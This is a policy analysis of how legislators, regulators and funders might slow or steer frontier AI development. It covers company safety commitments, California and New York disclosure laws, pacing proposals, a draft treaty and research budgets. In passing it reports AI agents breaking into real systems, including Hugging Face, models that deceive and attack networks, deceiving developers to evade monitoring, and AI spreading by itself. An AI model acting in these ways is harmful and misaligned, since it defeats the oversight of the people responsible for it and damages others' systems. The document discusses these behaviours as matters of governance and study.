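The leading developers began with "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to have certain safeguards in place before going further if a model reaches a certain capability. Anthropic pledged not to release models above set capability levels until its safety measures were strong enough, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compared these commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves as problems appear. Many of the commitments were vague, and the companies labelled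 them preliminary. Karnofsky suggested that critics look less at the lack of rigour and more at how often companies revise the policies and whether they settle the questions they left open.

OpenAI now writes a safety case before any major reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the older policies focused on releasing finished models and paid too little attention to development. The change fills a gap, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing. The company also says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

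But also in September, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. The group thinks this may have broken California law, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026).

Anthropic has delayed its next training run and now waits 14 days before doing research on future models with any new model that advances the frontier, except for safety work. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

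Outsiders can check very little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company decides for itself when it is ready and which work counts as safety work. The delay is more believable because Anthropic had listed it as a risk to investors in the October prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and two more models in November.

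Evaluators embedded in AI companies could provide the missing check. In his September essay, Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sit among the staff of some banks. They would confirm that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with four outside groups that let it redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

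Mowshowitz thinks neither company has given these evaluators the full access an employee would have, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. A board or regulator that relies on the evaluators should ask them what they could not see.

### Laws that make companies disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) turns some of these promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when it releases a new frontier model, summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. The law protects employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger.

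California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once the developer includes it there. But the developer writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the promises the state can enforce may not be the ones Anthropic takes most seriously.

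The maximum penalty is small. Legislators cut it from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Even for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties, $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue.

The law also defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could plausibly argue that the Hugging Face incident did not qualify, since nobody was hurt. Legislators who want near misses reported would need a broader definition.

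New York's version has the same narrow definition but stronger administration. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which large developers will fund, with the power to write further rules. California's law doesn't give its agency such broad power to make rules. Private citizens can't sue under the New York law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, so enforcement depends on how active the state chooses to be.

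California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older and broader laws when he sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face incident. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he is challenging (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also accuses the company of obstructing state investigations (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

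If California wins, general law may restrain developers more than the law written for AI does. But a lawsuit normally comes after the harm, which is too late for the worst catastrophes. Amodei wants companies to remain liable even when they comply with AI regulation, but argues that liability alone isn't enough.

### Testing, blocking and slowing

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator more direct powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models itself, demand access to them, require a provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A large company could face a fine hundreds of times bigger than California's maximum. But the Act is weak at guarding against loss of control, because it largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers may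 disagree about how far that exemption covers a dangerous internal test.

A stricter system would require a regulator to approve each model before release, so a slow or nervous regulator would hold back safe models needlessly. If the regulator only had the power to block releases, models would go ahead unless it objected, and a slow regulator would miss dangerous ones.

Amodei proposes a power to block commercial releases as well as a company's training and internal use of AI, with a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) supports this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, but expects disputes over judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature. The group still prefers this power to letting companies weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves.

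A limit on pace works differently, since it applies even when nobody can show that a particular model is dangerous. A waiting period keeps a new model out of research on its successors for a while, so that people have time to study it. Lifland estimated how much time such measures would buy:

| Measure | Delay until AI research is fully automated | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
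|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days' wait after every model improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Anthropic's 14 days' wait, if it kept this up | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its research continued in the meantime. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low and describes the estimates for the longer wait as very uncertain. The estimates still give legislators a reason to ask what a company's other researchers and computers will be doing during a pause.

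OpenAI has suggested capability thresholds based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word in a text. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports several problems with the proposal. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. The proposal doesn't name a first limit, a body to enforce it or a penalty. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

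### Why a company rarely slows down alone

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen, and held it back for more safety testing. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race Amodei had hoped to avoid began. TIME reports that the decision to hold the chatbot back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

In a simple game that shows the problem, two developers each choose whether to slow down or go fast. In each cell, the first number is how good the result is for developer A, and the second is how good it is for developer B.

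| | B slows down | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A goes fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by going fast whether B slows down (4 instead of 3) or goes fast (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) made the same comparison in July.

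Going fast always gains a company 1, so slowing down is the better choice only when the expected penalty for going fast exceeds 1. If inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a company that goes fast, and they impose a penalty *F* when they do, the expected penalty is *d* × *F*. A penalty of 5 therefore works if the chance of detection is above 20%, but a penalty of 1 doesn't work even if detection is certain.

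Inspectors' mistakes make compliance harder to secure. Suppose inspectors also have a 10% chance of wrongly penalising a company that did slow down. A company that complies then loses 0.5 on average, so the chance of catching a real violation has to be above 30% for complying to be the better choice.

Suppose going fast is worth $500 million to a company with revenue of $30 billion. A fine of $1 million would not deter it. A fine of 3% of revenue, or $900 million, would deter it if the chance of detection was above about 56%. California's and the EU's fines punish breaches of other duties, not speed, but this example shows how large a penalty for breaking a speed limit might have to be.

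A company could also promise to slow down only if its rivals do. That protects it from getting a payoff of 1 while a rival gets 4, but the more rivals there are, the less likely it is that all of them will cooperate. If six companies each had an independent 90% chance of cooperating, all six would do so only about 53% of the time. Each company would also need to know what the others were doing, and OpenAI says it now makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

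Rewards for caution can also change the game. In his November essay, Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which responsible companies attract better staff and more customers, and rivals copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. If such benefits were worth more than 1, a company would slow down even without a penalty. So far they have not been enough to slow every company. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

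The game also shows why people worry about a law that covers only one country. Suppose developer A faces a penalty of 5 with a 30% chance of detection, while B is abroad and faces none. A slows down and gets 1, while B goes fast and gets 4. The law has slowed A as intended, but the country that passed it may end up with less influence over how the technology develops.

### The argument over pacing in 2026

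In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces in full. They warned that AI research could soon be automated, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control them. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

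They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably helped attract support. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. An early count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories were a small minority at each company, but they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic.

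Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the statement was far too gentle. Soares wrote that if experts disagreed this much about the safety of a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. Some critics on the other side saw even preparing such tools as a step towards international tyranny.

By September, Amodei wanted to slow down as well as prepare. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that the Hugging Face incident had shown how a large group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

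Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to show the faults that matter now. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer networks, so researchers can learn much more from them. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for safety research.

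His plan had three steps: evaluators embedded at every leading company, coordination among companies and governments in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Some American legislators wanted the companies to start without waiting for governments. In a letter that month from the New York State Assembly (2026), they called for a negotiated agreement on the pace of development that third parties could verify.

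The November essay set out principles for a US law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small" is based on the idea that their size depends on how people build AI. A careful company can train its models better, examine them more closely and hold them back when something looks wrong. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

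Lifland replies that reducing the risks to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The AI Futures Project does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up the research. A slowdown that long would outlast America's lead over China, so the group thinks it would require an international agreement. It wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations. If the talks failed and China kept racing, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

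Despite their differences, both sides support mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, waiting periods and a power to block models. Their disagreement depends mainly on how much time safety research needs. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the research needs one extra year, the United States could get much of that time by slowing down until Chinese developers catch up, but no domestic law could provide ten years.

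Neither side has shown how long the safety research will take. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how he would notice if he were wrong. The AI Futures Project's view that many years are needed is also a judgement about research nobody has done yet. A legislator could ask each side which safety results it expects within a year, and what it would conclude if they didn't arrive.

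### What a treaty would involve

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement binding only the two countries might last a couple of years before a third country caught up. Their treaty therefore starts with the United States and China, which would govern it through an executive council, and aims to include every country.

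The treaty would ban training that uses more than 10^24 operations. Training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 would require approval and monitoring, and smaller projects would require neither. People could keep using existing AI systems, but the limits on new ones would be very strict. The upper threshold is a hundredth of the one in California's law, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation to train as the treaty would allow.

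Governments would check compliance through the specialised chips that AI needs. They would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and move any large group of them into monitored buildings. A group would count as large if it had more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The treaty would also restrict some research, because better methods could produce a dangerous model with less computation. Interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers would help enforce the research restrictions.

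Scher and colleagues admit that this would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and possibly exposing secrets to inspectors. They think it is still worth doing because even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They also accept that the political will doesn't exist yet.

### Objections to a slowdown

The Trump administration has instead tried to limit state regulation of AI. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that an executive order from President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". The administration's later policy framework called for federal law to override state laws, including those on AI development. Amodei, by contrast, wants federal law to set a minimum that states can mostly exceed.

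American officials can also point to the poor state of arms control. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no effective way to verify compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026).

Chinese officials might reasonably conclude that Amodei's plan asks China to accept second place. He wants China's cooperation on safety but would keep the American chip export controls that China has long opposed, and he argues that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice America's lead. The MIRI treaty offers China more, since it gives both countries equal standing on the council and stops both, but those terms make it harder to win support in Washington.

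Antitrust law is another obstacle, because agreements between competitors to hold back a product usually harm customers and are therefore legally suspect. Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. Altman says that companies can begin safety work without an antitrust exemption. In September, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, as AP reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. A legal requirement to slow down would largely avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with its rivals.

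Some critics worry more about how limits on AI would be enforced than about slower development. According to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*, OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. The MIRI treaty would monitor chips and researchers rather than everybody's computers, but governments would still have to search for hidden hardware and question scientists about their work. Monitoring would become more intrusive if dangerous models could run on less equipment.

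Others worry about who would hold the power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also argued that rules written with the leading companies would protect them from competition, according to Freedom Bunker. California's revenue threshold partly addresses the competition concern by sparing small firms the heaviest duties. Rules against secret or arbitrary decisions and a right to appeal to a court would help constrain officials. Doing nothing would also concentrate power if one company got far ahead, a danger Altman ranks alongside loss of control.

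### How waiting could remove the option

Many people would prefer to restrict AI only if the danger becomes clearer. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines whether governments would still be able to do so by then. Barnett also works at MIRI and assumes a system much like its proposed treaty, but the analysis matters to anyone who wants to keep a slowdown available as a last resort.

Training a leading model takes a huge number of chips, which are hard to hide, but running the finished model takes only a few. Preventing people from training a dangerous model is therefore much easier than controlling it afterwards. The files for the largest open models total about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Even a government that deleted every copy of a dangerous model could not reliably prove this to a rival.

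Better algorithms also weaken any limit on computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today. That requirement would fall to 10^24 in a little over four years at the slow rate, or just over one year at the fast rate. A treaty banning training above 10^24 operations would then no longer prevent anyone from training the model. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting ever smaller groups of chips.

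Barnett sorts the possible setbacks by how hard they would be to undo:

| Hard to undo | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms become known; somebody trains or releases a dangerous model; an AI system spreads by itself |
| Difficult | Chips spread to many hidden places; more countries learn to make them; society comes to depend on AI |
| Possible to reverse | AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody is willing to enforce the rules |

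This grading is a judgement, and there may be no visible point at which restraint becomes impossible. Some of the trends could also slow without government action. Barnett doesn't expect chip-making to spread quickly, for example, because it is so complex. But the table gives a reason to treat different kinds of delay differently. A legislature can hold a postponed vote on inspections the following year, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

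Barnett recommends measures much milder than a halt. Governments would keep track of advanced chips, require new ones to report their location, and keep the machines that make them in countries likely to accept inspections. They would also fund ways to tell training from ordinary use, require companies to report new capabilities and incidents, and start exchanging information with China. Barnett thinks the present costs would be relatively small. Another measure is to rent computing power to small buyers instead of selling them chips. This would make the chips easier to track, but it would leave more of the world's computing power with a few large companies, even if no slowdown ever came.

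## Deciding whether to cut, keep or redirect funding

Public agencies, foundations and company boards can influence AI without new laws because they decide which research to fund. People who think distant or unproven catastrophes don't justify funding cuts often predict that talk of catastrophe will frighten funders away. More than ten years of spending figures are now available to check that prediction.

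### The dispute that began in 2015

In June 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, held a panel discussion on superintelligence. Its president, Robert Atkinson, warned that too much talk of "doomsday scenarios" could dry up research funds or cause a backlash that stopped progress on AI, according to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*

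The following January, the foundation gave its annual Luddite Award, for the year's worst anti-technology idea, to "alarmists" about AI. ITIF (2016) argued that panic could discourage public and private investment. In a longer report later that year, ITIF compared AI systems to shovels and tractors and warned that developing AI more slowly would slow income growth and progress in health care and the environment.

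ITIF's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023) responded to a statement by leading AI experts that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It called many AI risks "vague and speculative" and urged governments to wait and see how well existing laws could address them. By then ITIF was arguing mainly against hasty regulation, and the article did not repeat the warning about research budgets.

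Stuart Russell and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark had answered the original warning in December 2015 with *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, which argued that safety research protects the field's future. If an AI system failed badly, as automated trading did in the stock market's 2010 "Flash Crash," the public might lose confidence and AI research might slow down. The hardest safety questions could also take decades to answer, so it made sense to start early even if superintelligence was far away.

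Russell and Tegmark added that the feared cuts were not happening. They said AI had attracted more investment than ever during two years of public worry, including $10 million from Elon Musk for safety research and $1 billion for the newly founded OpenAI. The $1 billion was only a pledge, and OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations. But total investment in AI was growing, as Russell and Tegmark said.

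They also accused Atkinson of suggesting that researchers should hide possible dangers to protect their budgets. This objection would hold even if his prediction had been correct, because a true warning can still cost researchers money, and funders can't make sensible decisions if they never hear such warnings.

The two sides were much closer on what to fund. Atkinson agreed that work on safety precautions should already be under way. According to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, Manuela Veloso, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that machines would soon combine abilities such as language and planning. Yet she asked for more research money to build protections into AI. Nate Soares complained that billions of dollars a year went into making machines more capable, while researchers spent very little time making them conform to humanity's goals. He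 said he was not asking anyone to stop AI research.

The panellists guessed that superintelligence might take anywhere from 5 to 150 years to arrive, but they broadly agreed that researchers should work on making machines behave as designed. A funder therefore doesn't have to decide which guess is right before paying for that work.

### What happened to the money

The private spending figures in the table come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and cover investments in AI companies, mergers and share offerings worldwide. The federal figures from 2024 onwards combine the core and related AI research listed in the National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026). The 2023 figure comes from an older count by NITRD, the federal programme for computing research, and the 2015 figure is a White House estimate.

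| Year | Private deals worldwide | US federal AI research (fiscal year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $25.4 billion | About $1.1 billion (unclassified work only) |
| 2021 | $360.7 billion | – |
| 2022 | $253.3 billion | – |
| 2023 | $201.0 billion | $3.1 billion (non-defence work only) |
| 2024 | $253.0 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 2025 | $581.7 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 2026 | – | $2.8 billion (the president's request) |

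Private deals grew about 23-fold in ten years, before adjusting for inflation. Federal research also grew a lot, but changing definitions make it hard to say exactly how much.

Even these private totals are far too low as a measure of all spending on AI. The series excludes big listed technology companies and any company's spending on its own research, buildings and equipment, according to Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026). Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the combined planned capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion for 2026. That is roughly three times what they spent two years earlier, and most of it is for AI, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). With Oracle and four Chinese companies, the total is $957 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex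 to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

Private deals fell in 2022 and 2023, but the decline began before the extinction statement and the open letter calling for a six-month pause, both of which came out in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) recorded that private AI investment fell in 2022 for the first time in a decade. About three-quarters of the further drop in 2023 came from mergers and acquisitions, which tend to fall when interest rates rise, as rates did in both years. Investment then recovered while the warnings continued.

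The federal request for 2026 would have cut funding for AI research by 33% from the year before, which looks more like the cut Atkinson feared. But it did not single out AI, because funding for the wider computing research programme would also have fallen by 33%. The National Science and Technology Council attributes the reductions mainly to a search for efficiency and to the fact that actual spending tends to exceed requests. It also gives "U.S. global dominance in AI" as an aim of the research, which suggests that fear of AI did not motivate the cuts.

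The administration tried to protect AI from much deeper cuts at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's university research. It proposed reducing the agency's budget from about $9.1 billion to $3.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. The budget NSF published showed AI funding rising slightly, from $636 million in 2024 to $655 million. The government-wide count, which includes more kinds of work, shows NSF's AI research falling by 42% from 2025, still less than the 57% cut proposed for the whole agency. When NSF cancelled grants in 2025, its stated targets included work on diversity and misinformation.

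Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts. NSF's budget fell by 3.4%, its research account stayed level, and the Department of Energy's advanced computing programme grew by 7.7% (Zhang, *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts*, 2026). For 2027, the president requested $4.0 billion for NSF, while a House bill would provide $7.0 billion, a fifth less than NSF received in 2026 (COSSA, *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis*, 2026). The White House also wants to spend $1.2 billion on AI supercomputers while cutting non-defence research by 10% (Buntz, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*, 2026).

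No government is known to have cut AI research because of warnings about catastrophic scenarios. Spending might have grown even faster without those warnings, but fear of AI also brought money in, since people worried about the technology founded both OpenAI and Anthropic.

The closest thing to the backlash Atkinson predicted came in autumn 2026, when OpenAI paused some training and Anthropic delayed its next model. Both companies acted after AI agents had broken into real computer systems, which fits Russell and Tegmark's prediction better than Atkinson's. Neither decision visibly changed the big technology companies' spending plans. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October, but only because suppliers delivered computing capacity late.

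Investors are worried instead about returns. In a November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a cut within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Five large companies had just spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in a quarter than their businesses generated. One portfolio manager quoted in The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) said investors were wondering how the spending would pay off.

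### When AI lost its funding before

AI research has lost funding on a large scale before, also because of disappointing results. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* quotes this and similar forecasts, and describes two "AI winters" in which progress slowed and funding fell.

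The turning point in Britain was a report by the mathematician James Lighthill, which the Science Research Council published in 1973. Lighthill concluded that AI had not delivered what its supporters had promised. Methods that worked on toy problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. He was concerned that most AI did not work, not that it might become too powerful. After the report, public funding shrank to a few universities and did not recover properly until a new government computing programme began in 1983.

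Anyone who wants to protect AI research budgets should therefore worry at least as much about exaggerated promises as about exaggerated dangers.

### When funders held back because of a danger

Biology provides better examples of funders and scientists holding back because of a danger nobody had proved.

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that such bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest recombinant DNA experiments.

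The pause ended in February 1975 with a conference at Asilomar in California, where scientists agreed on stricter containment for riskier work. The following year the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants. Most of the postponed work was delayed by about seven months, though some experiments waited years and laboratories had to pay for better containment. The feared epidemics never came, and NIH gradually relaxed the rules. The pause was probably stricter than it needed to be, but it did not ruin the field. By 1978, scientists had used the technique to make human insulin in bacteria.

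The American pause on gain-of-function research lasted longer. In this work, scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn how a pandemic might start. In 2011, two teams alarmed many colleagues by making bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets. Then, in the summer of 2014, government laboratories had a series of accidents, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. That October, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses.

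The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for each risky proposal. According to Francis Collins, the NIH director at the time, the pause had stopped 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions. Its benefits are much harder to determine, because nobody would know if it had prevented an accident.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The White House linked the order to the theory that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory. Officials had 120 days to write a replacement policy, but the deadline passed in September without one. The temporary halt had no automatic end, so researchers had to keep waiting. Meanwhile, NIH had flagged dozens of projects, including research on tuberculosis, and scientists complained that the definition was too vague.

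The case most like the AI debate concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms. All known organisms use the same form of each main type, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists thought the technology was at least a decade away, but asked funders to make clear that they would not support attempts to create mirror bacteria.

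That danger was speculative and distant, and some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells themselves. The group based its call on analysis, not on an accident or experiment. It proposed no end date and said its recommendation should stand unless strong evidence emerged that mirror life would be safe. Little has been lost so far, because few people were working towards a complete mirror bacterium and the scientists did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines.

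These cases make it hard to defend a rule that funders should never withhold money over an unproven danger. But each pause covered only a narrow kind of experiment, while other biology research continued. A similar decision about AI might be to refuse grants for building agents that copy themselves onto other people's computers. Halving the whole AI budget would be more like the broad cuts that followed the Lighthill report.

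Public funders also had far more influence over these areas of biology than they now have over AI, because Berg's colleagues mostly worked at universities that depended on public grants.

### Sorting the money

A funder can start by separating capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, from safety research, which makes harm less likely. Computing power needs a third category because researchers can use it for either. Some public spending fits none of these categories well. For example, much of NIH's AI research uses AI to study diseases.

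The line between capability and safety isn't always clear. Researchers developed training from human preferences partly to make AI systems safer, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. Funders can ask what a successful project would let developers do that they can't do now, and whether developers would want the result even if they weren't worried about safety. If they would, they will probably pay for the work themselves.

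The effect of a cut depends on how much of the money somebody else would replace. Suppose an agency spends $100 million on capability research and $100 million on safety research. If it withdrew, companies and foundations would replace 90% of the capability money but only 20% of the safety money. Suppose also that a new public dollar for safety displaces 20 cents of other funding. These percentages are invented, but they give the following results:

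| Decision | Change in capability research | Change in safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Halve both budgets | −$5 million | −$40 million |
| Halve the capability budget only | −$5 million | None |
| Move half the capability budget to safety | −$5 million | +$40 million |

Halving both budgets does eight times as much damage to safety research as to capability research. So if an agency cut AI research across the board because it feared advanced AI, it could make the problem worse. Moving money from capability research to safety research slows capability research by the same small amount and greatly increases safety research.

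Funders have reason to be careful about moving too much money into safety research at once, because applicants can relabel their existing work as safety research and there may not be enough good researchers to use a sudden increase well. A funder could raise the amount in stages and ask independent reviewers whether the first projects had produced anything useful. The total amount worth spending on safety research also depends on how much risk it removes.

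A company that takes over a line of university research may keep the results secret and won't necessarily train as many students. A public funder may therefore have good reason to keep paying for capability research that would happen without its money.

### Cutting, redirecting or attaching conditions

Cutting funding makes most sense when a project is dangerous in itself and few others would pay for it. Work to create mirror bacteria meets both conditions, but many others would pay for most AI capability research.

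Redirecting funding is better when the work is not especially dangerous but companies would do it anyway. A company can redirect people and computers as well as grants, and Anthropic has redirected some of its engineers.

Conditions on funding suit research that is valuable but could go wrong if done carelessly. After the 2015 panel, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, suggested that AI researchers applying to NSF should explain the social implications of their work, but he did not want an ethics panel to review the answers. This requirement would have taken little effort, but it probably would not have stopped a careless experiment. NIH's rules on recombinant DNA were much stronger, because they specified what containment laboratories had to use, and an institution that ignored them could lose its funding.

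An AI funder could similarly require researchers to have outsiders check any sandbox in which agents practise hacking, report escapes promptly, and complete safety tests before publishing a model's weights. It should also decide in advance what would end each restriction. The Asilomar conference set rules under which scientists could resume work, while the 2025 order left many researchers unsure whether it covered their projects.

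Grant conditions only bind those who want the grant. Governments may have more influence over AI companies by buying from them than by offering them grants. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Desouza, 2026) finds that federal AI spending is rising sharply and is concentrated in the Defense Department. A company that would never apply for an NSF grant might accept extra testing to win a defence contract.

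### What halving the public budget would do

If Congress halved federal funding for AI research, it would save about $2.1 billion, based on the 2025 figure of $4.2 billion. That figure is a better starting point than the 2026 request because it reflects money Congress approved.

The four companies in Fitzgerald's tally plan to spend about $730 billion this year. If all of that counts as AI spending, public and private spending totals about $734 billion, and the cut would reduce it by 0.3%. According to PYMNTS, five large technology companies spend roughly $2.5 billion a day on property and equipment, so they spend as much as the cut would save in about 20 hours.

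This comparison understates the importance of public money, since most of the companies' spending goes on buildings and chips, many of which serve customers. But even if only a twentieth of the $730 billion supported research, the cut would reduce combined public and private research spending by just 5%. Private spending is also growing so fast that it would soon make up the difference in dollars.

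But it would not replace the same work. The next table shows the cut split evenly across agencies, using the National Science and Technology Council's figures for 2025.

| Agency | AI research, 2025 | Loss if halved |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | $1,265 million | $632 million |
| National Science Foundation | $890 million | $445 million |
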